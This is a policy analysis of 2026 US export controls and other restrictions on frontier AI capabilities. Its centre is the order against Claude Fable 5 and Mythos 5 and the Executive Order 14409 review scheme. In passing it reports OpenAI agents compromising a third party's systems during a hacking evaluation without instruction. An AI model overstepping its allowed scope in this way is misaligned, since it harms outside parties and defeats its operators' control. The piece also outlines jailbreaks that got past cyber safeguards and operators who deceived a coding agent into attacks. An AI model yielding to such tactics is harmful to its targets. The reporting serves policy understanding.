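# Choosing Which Frontier AI Capabilities to Restrict: Export Controls, Thresholds and Policy

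## Models, capabilities and export controls: the background

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. Each new leading model raises that level, so which models count as frontier changes over time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models.

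For several years the US government relied largely on voluntary testing agreements with AI companies. In 2026 it began to restrict particular models because of what they could do, above all break into computer systems. In June it required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Most of a frontier model's capabilities raise no concern, so governments that want to restrict some of them have to decide which ones justify it, how much ability is too much, and what the restriction should apply to.

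### What a regulator can act on

Developers train frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips, which customs officers can stop at a border. The United States began by restricting exports of these chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how it tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China from October 2022, then extended them to other countries through which the goods might reach China. But a company can also rent chips in someone else's data centre, in which case customs has no shipment to stop. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses that gap. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies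 with headquarters in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

Regulators can also count the arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. Engineers measure this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which stricter rules apply.

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers it learns from data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, and they can be copied as easily as any other file. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download them and cannot recall them afterwards. Open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year in late 2025, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

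The United States has listed model weights as a controlled item only once. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an entry for closed-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule on data centres deleted the entry.

Most people who use a closed model never receive its weights. They send a request over the internet to the developer's machines and get an answer back. A developer can therefore cut off access quickly, and so can a government with power over the developer. Whether such remote use counts as an export is legally disputed.

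Developers also build in safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are refusals learned in training, and others are classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Safeguards are the most precise of the available targets for regulation because they let a regulator restrict the harmful fraction of a model's output and leave the rest alone. However, the 2025 update reported tests in which sophisticated attackers got past them around half of the time when given ten attempts. Safeguards on open-weight models are weaker still, because whoever runs the model can alter it. They may do little even before anyone alters the model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test frontier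 models, found that the safeguards on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

A government can also restrict who uses a model, either by limiting it to customers the government trusts or by excluding people by nationality, provided the developer knows who its customers are. In June 2026, Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it switched its two models off for everyone.

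### Why a capability is harder to control than an object

An export official can describe a chip by its performance, and a buyer who cannot get that chip can still buy others. Officials cannot separate a model's abilities in this way, because the weights that let it find a flaw in a web browser also let it debug a payroll program or summarise a contract. A rule that withholds the model therefore withholds all of these abilities, including from users with no interest in hacking. Those users presumably include most of the businesses that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, which had built the withdrawn models into their daily work and stopped mid-task.

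Even a single capability can be used for both harm and benefit. Defenders trying to repair a software flaw and attackers trying to exploit it both have to find it first. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, in time for its maintainers to patch it before attackers used it. Two months later Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state, using Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. The operators had told the model that it was doing defensive security testing, and by Woodward and Rogoyski's account it then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Safeguards based on a request's content have trouble with such deception because honest and dishonest requests can be worded identically.

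A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, which may differ considerably from what it does by default or what its safeguards allow. When AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they ran the American models without their system-level safeguards, so those models' scores are for versions that ordinary customers do not get. Regulators often care more about uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available to them. A model can score well on a test but add little uplift if a search engine would have worked as well.

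Models' abilities also change quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A capability threshold, the level of ability at which stricter rules apply, can therefore cover one model when officials write it and a dozen by the time they enforce it.

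### The candidate capabilities

Six abilities recur in proposals for what to restrict.

- Cyber-offence is the ability to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and move through a network without permission.
- Persuasion and manipulation cover changing what people believe or do, including by deception or by playing on their weaknesses.
- Help with biological and chemical weapons means supplying knowledge or practical troubleshooting that brings a person closer to making or using one.
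- Code-breaking is finding weaknesses in the cryptography that protects messages, payments and digital signatures.
- Automated AI research is doing the work of AI researchers, so that today's models speed up the making of their successors.
- Escape from human control means acting outside the limits that a model's operators set, in ways they cannot readily detect or reverse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons as risks from malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, so regulators can reduce it somewhat by restricting who may use a model. Loss of control can occur without such a person, and may happen inside the developer's own building before any customer has seen the model. The report has no separate chapter on code-breaking or automated AI research. Code-breaking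 fits easily under cyber-offence, but automated research fits badly under any heading because the work itself harms nobody and the concern is what it produces.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an overview from November, concludes that the strength of the evidence and the severity of the harm both vary by risk. The US government's test for a dangerous model covers only cyber capability.

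### How an export control works

An export control requires a government licence before an item, software or technology goes to a foreign destination or person. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods with military uses, matter most here. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

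An exporter first checks whether the EAR cover the item at all. Technology and software that are already publicly available mostly fall outside, an exemption of obvious interest to anyone who publishes model weights. (Some encryption software stays inside even when public, a remnant of the 1990s, when the United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption and largely gave up by 2000.)

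The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips, for example, come under 3A090. Items that the regulations cover but the list omits fall into a residual class, EAR99, and often need no licence. BIS can also place an item in a temporary series, 0Y521, while it decides on a permanent entry. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could use this series for AI models once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it.

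The exporter then looks up the destination in the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for each country and a column for each reason for control, such as national security or missile technology. An X where the row and column meet means that the exporter needs a licence.

Even when the chart shows no license requirement, a sale may still be prohibited because of the end user or end use. These prohibitions apply to every item under the EAR, listed or not. For example, exporters may not sell to people under a denial order or go ahead with a sale that they know will lead to a violation. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS reminded exporters that suppliers need a license to sell advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in another country.

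If an exporter needs a licence, a published License Exception may remove the requirement, though generally not when the problem is the end user or the end use. Without an exception, the exporter must apply to BIS, which decides under a stated policy ranging from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. BIS can tighten or loosen controls by changing this policy alone. In January 2026, it moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to security conditions, but kept the chips on the control list. Violations can be expensive. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (Miller & Chevalier, 2026) reports that the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed re-exports, twice the value of the transactions.

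The deemed export rule also matters a great deal for AI. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, but releasing object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, does not. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not cover naturalised citizens or permanent residents, and for someone with two foreign nationalities it generally uses the more recent one. An engineer on a work visa can therefore need a licence to see a colleague's controlled work. The June 2026 order applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

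The other device is the is-informed letter, by which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The government publishes no rule and takes no public comment. In April 2025 Nvidia and AMD received such letters about chips they had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion worth of its H20 chips as a result, according to HSF Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach*. Officials can issue a letter quickly, which is useful when they think a danger is days away, but every other company has to guess which exports need a licence.

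### The other instruments

Export controls restrict goods based on their destination and recipient. They do not apply to a dangerous user inside the country unless that user is foreign, so governments have used other tools.

In a release review, officials examine a model before the public gets it. The current US scheme rests on *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register in June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency designates a model a "covered frontier model" if it passes a threshold on a classified benchmark of cyber capability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes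 that the scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find problems. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

Under staged access, defenders and other vetted customers get a model before everyone else. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that such requests, coming two weeks after the order against Anthropic, amount to de facto licensing. The timing gives this argument some support, as does OpenAI's chief executive calling the delay "bad news",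 but neither shows what OpenAI would have done if the government had made its request without the recent order.

Legislatures can also require developers to do things such as test models before release or disclose the results. The US Congressional Research Service lists bills and drafts that would impose such duties. Bans go further, and some campaigners want international "red lines" that no developer may cross. Bans on conduct are much older, and Executive Order 14409 also relies on them by directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

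### Restrict what?

Four answers are now in circulation.

- Restrict the few capabilities that threaten national security, with cyber-offence at the head of the list, and leave everything else alone.
- Publish a broad list of dangerous capabilities, and include manipulation and loss of control on it.
- Draw the line at training compute, which regulators can count before anyone knows what the finished model can do.
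- Stop sorting models by capability, and regulate the companies that build them and the uses people make of them.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Any list of restricted capabilities requires tests that can distinguish a dangerous level of ability from a merely impressive one. The case for putting cyber-offence first weakens if the same models help defenders more than attackers, and the case for a broad list depends in part on whether AI persuasion works well enough to be included. Biological weapons, code-breaking and automated AI research each raise the same question, with different evidence. It is also unclear whether the law, which Congress wrote with goods and blueprints in mind, covers a model running on a server in Virginia. All four positions must also address foreign availability, meaning whether buyers abroad can get a comparable model from a source the control does not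 reach.

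## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department issued the order to Anthropic in an is-informed letter sent on 12 June 2026. HSF Kramer (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The controls lasted eighteen days, and the government and Anthropic gave different accounts of what led to them.

### One model, two products

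Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model and cost the same, but they differ in their safeguards and in who may use them.

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also look for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it instead. In early data this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 came without the cyber safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of security firms and infrastructure providers that Anthropic had been building since April. The members were to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them.

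Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would therefore have had Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic said at the time that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them take enough time and resources that it could catch them.

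The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a safety margin and says the company made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can get requests in this margin past the classifiers without giving access to anything dangerous, and much of the later argument was about whether that had happened.

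### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace this to a contract dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a supply chain risk. Glasswing caused further friction. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

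The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers found a way past a safeguard while testing the new model. On 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned this during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those from other companies. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

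The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of how that might happen.

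By about 10 pm, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. Its other models remained available.

### What the bypass showed

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, the company had mentioned only that the model identified a few minor flaws that were already known.

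Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker no more help than products that remained on sale throughout the shutdown.

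Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also found it odd that the capabilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

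However, the comparison measures only what the Amazon researchers got out of the model, and a more determined attacker might have got more by the same route. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had reached only into the safety margin. David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had previously led the administration's AI policy, disagreed. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that a bypass enabling someone to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Nothing that Anthropic or Moussouris described amounts to operating a cyberweapon, but AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak makes the general worry reasonable.

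CAISI tested both the original safeguards and their replacements. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That finding makes it harder to justify the order on the grounds that the original safeguards were weak, but officials may not have had it when they acted. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #5*, said that CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the episode. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one.

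### Two accounts of 12 June

Sacks gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report in which another official described export controls as "a last resort" after hours of begging. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

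A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would say only that there was a "national security threat". The company also said it had told the government about the release several times beforehand and had received explicit approval.

The accounts conflict over how much warning Anthropic had, and this can't be settled because the sources on both sides are anonymous. Their other claims are easier to reconcile. Anthropic had said publicly that people would find jailbreaks, so the official was right that it knew. Officials could also have approved the launch in good faith and changed their minds after hearing from Amazon. The main disagreement was about how severe this jailbreak was. Anthropic argued that it was too minor to justify a recall, while the source close to the government's thinking took that argument as a "lack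 of seriousness".

The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a source in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). This would explain the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does, but the claim rests on a single anonymous source. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the company's earlier disputes with the government. A week after the letter, President Trump said that he did not see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

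### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the national cyber director, the Treasury and the White House science office joined the technical talks. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. A customer with staff in Canada later sued.

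On 26 June Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let Anthropic supply the model without a licence to a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. More than 100 American institutions regained access. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

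Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale around the world on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic agreed to in return:

- to look for security risks proactively and address them;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

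Lutnick's letter allows the department to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

Anthropic published its own, more detailed promises. When a new model materially advances the frontier in an area that matters for national security, the company will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to help them. It will quickly notify officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It will also set up teams and provide computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared, voluntary industry standard. Anthropic acknowledges that some of this continues work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so it is hard to say how much resulted from the order.

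HSF Kramer notes that the company also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. That information might let it obey a similar order in future without cutting off Americans.

### What the order restricted

As written, the order restricted foreign access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter applied to the two models and did not mention individual outputs, such as a piece of exploit code. If Anthropic had been able to identify its foreign users, a criminal in Ohio could have kept access to Fable 5 while an accountant in Toronto lost it. A jailbreak works equally well for people of any nationality, so restricting foreigners was poorly suited to the problem that had prompted the order.

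The government seems to have decided which products to worry about based on the underlying models' capability. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. This explains why Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though they could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. But capability does not explain how the episode ended, because the underlying model did not change between 12 and 30 June.

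Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first, with the government relying on knowing who its users were. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would end up with someone else, and he allowed foreign employees of approved organisations to use it. Officials apparently no longer objected to users' nationality once they trusted the employer.

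They could not vet the users of Fable 5 in this way because it was for sale to the public. Its return depended on safeguards. The main technical change Anthropic disclosed was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the Amazon report.

It is still unclear how reliable a model's safeguards must be to avoid such an order. During the talks, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many experts in AI security say that no developer knows how to build them. The government eventually accepted a classifier that blocks one technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic had warned that if every developer had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company is now drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which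 officials could use as a reference.

### The cost in harmless requests

Anthropic said that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Mercor, a company that runs AI benchmarks, tested Fable 5 in June and again after its return, and reported the results in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. On Mercor's software engineering benchmark, the model's score fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8 per cent. Opus 4.8, which takes over when the classifier blocks a request, scored 45.3 per cent, so the change roughly halved Fable 5's lead over the older model.

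The largest drop was in debugging, where Fable 5's score on diagnosing faults from the records of a running system fell from 69.7 to 50.3 per cent. Its score fell only two points on tasks that involve connecting pieces of software, and barely changed on a separate benchmark of office work for professional firms. Defenders' work includes both diagnosing faults and searching for vulnerabilities. The two look similar, which is presumably why the classifier has trouble distinguishing them.

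Anthropic loosened its safeguards two months later, when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It said that some users would see roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By then Anthropic had started to lose business because of the interventions. The founder of a company that routes customers' requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of them.

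## The case for restricting a few capabilities that threaten national security

When officials acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they had published no rule about which abilities justify a restriction. One proposal is to restrict very few. Its supporters argue that almost everything a frontier model can do is useful or harmless, and that restricting a general-purpose model takes some of those abilities away from people who meant no harm. They think a government should act in advance only when the harm would be enormous, AI makes it newly possible, testers can measure the ability, and the damage would be hard to undo. Courts, police and ordinary regulators can deal with everything else after the fact. Supporters want security agencies to decide which abilities meet these conditions, because the agencies know how hostile states attack computer systems and can use secret information that companies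 and universities cannot.

OpenAI has published detailed criteria of this kind for its own use, and the Trump administration has built institutions to match.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for deciding when a model needs extra protection. OpenAI starts from the belief that only "a limited number" of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. It tracks a capability most closely if the risk passes five tests:

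- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the threat could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
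- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure can remedy it.

OpenAI concluded that three capabilities meet its criteria for tracking: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyber-offence, and AI self-improvement. It stopped tracking persuasion because the risks did not meet those criteria.

These tests come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, the company still used version 2's definition of the top level of cyber capability when it assessed its new model Astra.

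Serious harm from cyber-offence is clearly plausible, because smaller versions of it have already occurred. One was the 2025 campaign that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state. In another incident, involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents compromised a third party's systems during a hacking evaluation, without any malicious user telling them to.

The ability to write exploits is also unusually easy to measure, since an exploit either runs or it doesn't. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so the company assembled 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers did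 not know about. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. The ability to make biological weapons is harder to test, because equally direct evidence would require making one.

The severity test is harder to pass, although it requires only a plausible threat model. OpenAI's threat model is that one person could use a model to find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software, including military and industrial systems. Neither the 2025 campaign nor the Hugging Face incident came close to causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cyber-offence passes because of what attackers might do with models like Astra, and predicting that requires extrapolating a good deal from the ability to break into a browser.

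Hacking existed in 2021, so cyber-offence counts as net new only because the test takes scale, cost and type of attacker into account. An operation that once needed an intelligence service might soon need only a few people with an AI subscription. But because the baseline is fixed at 2021, an ability remains "net new" even after a dozen models on the market have it. Passing the test therefore does not show that restricting one more model would achieve anything, which was Anthropic's complaint about the order against Fable 5. OpenAI deals with this problem separately. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI publicly admits the change and stays more protective than the other developer.

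Cyber-offence meets the last test because its harm can be "instantaneous". Much of the damage is repairable, since defenders can patch a flaw and restore files from backups. But an attack that shuts down a hospital's systems does harm the same day, however good the backups are.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the tests cover only specific, named and measurable threats, and that something else might go wrong. Nobody doubts that nuclear weapons are a severe threat, for example, yet OpenAI moved nuclear capabilities to a lower tier for further research. Its reasons included physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, and a company's inability to fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A list built on these tests therefore depends partly on what its compilers can measure. Supporters of the narrow position can use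 this to support their case, since government laboratories with security clearances can run tests that OpenAI cannot.

Passing the five tests also does not settle what to do about a capability. OpenAI argues in the same document that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. A model that reaches its "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first model it had rated Critical.

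OpenAI released Astra anyway two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. This is close to what the narrow position recommends, because OpenAI held back one ability and sold the rest. The approach depends on how well the safeguards work. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring have to catch the remainder, about one request in twelve. OpenAI also expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security.

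### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders decide whether a model is too dangerous. President Trump gave the government part of that judgement when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but accepts that advanced AI raises new national security considerations.

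Much of the order concerns cyber defence. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. He told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. Those tools may include covered frontier models, which the rest of the scheme treats as dangerous.

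In section 3, which covers the review of new models, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director determines the threshold in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that an intelligence agency makes this decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Commerce Department, which includes that institute, has a consulting role in designing the scheme, but Trump did not name it among those the director must consult on the threshold.

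The wording does not make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* assumes the director will rule on each one.

A developer that joins the voluntary framework can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early. Officials must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The government can have access for up to 30 days, ending when the first trusted partner gets the model, which may be well before the public does. Trump set no limit on how long the trusted partners may have the model before the public, and no procedure to follow if officials find something alarming. An earlier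 draft asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

The Center for American Progress calls the administration's later actions a "stark contradiction" of the clause in section 3 that disclaims mandatory licensing. That is fair as a description of the policy, but the clause means only that section 3 itself creates no power to license models. Another section preserves the authority each agency already has by law, and the Commerce Department used its existing export powers against Anthropic. A developer could not have enforced the clause anyway, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

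The scheme is narrower than OpenAI's own list, which also includes biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. Trump did not explain the omission. The most likely reason is that the administration was reacting to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities in April. But anyone who uses the five tests to defend the order needs a better reason for leaving out two capabilities that OpenAI thinks pass them.

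### The scheme in practice

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something like this review before the framework existed. Before the limited release on 26 June, the company told officials about the model's capabilities and named the partners taking part.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber capability. Its own rules allowed it to sell a model with that rating once the safeguards were good enough, but officials wanted a slower release. It is unclear what standard they applied, because the classified benchmark was not due until August.

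After the administration kept the finished framework secret, several senators wrote to ask for information about it. According to Conner, outsiders still did not know by October who had access to the framework or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Whether developers can share models matters to Britain's AISI, which can test American models only if their developers let it.

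The government may be doing more than it has announced. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or say what "rejected" means, so officials may have issued orders or made requests that companies chose to follow. The models could also include some whose troubles were already public, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

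The NSA says it is not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency was responding to reports that it had asked companies to pause research on breaking encryption, so it is hard to tell whether it also disputes the claim about rejected models.

VandeHei approves of the cooperation between the government and the companies, calling it "smart, proactive thinking". His practical reason for putting the NSA in charge is that no other federal agency has the expertise and staff to attack leading models in search of weaknesses. Those who prefer a civilian regulator would have to build one first, or let the NSA do the testing and have another body make the decision.

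### The dispute over secrecy

Critics of the scheme object more to the secret threshold than to testing. The Center for American Progress calls the scheme de facto licensing because the president controls what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. A company that does not know the standard must start an expensive training run without knowing whether it will be able to sell the resulting model on time.

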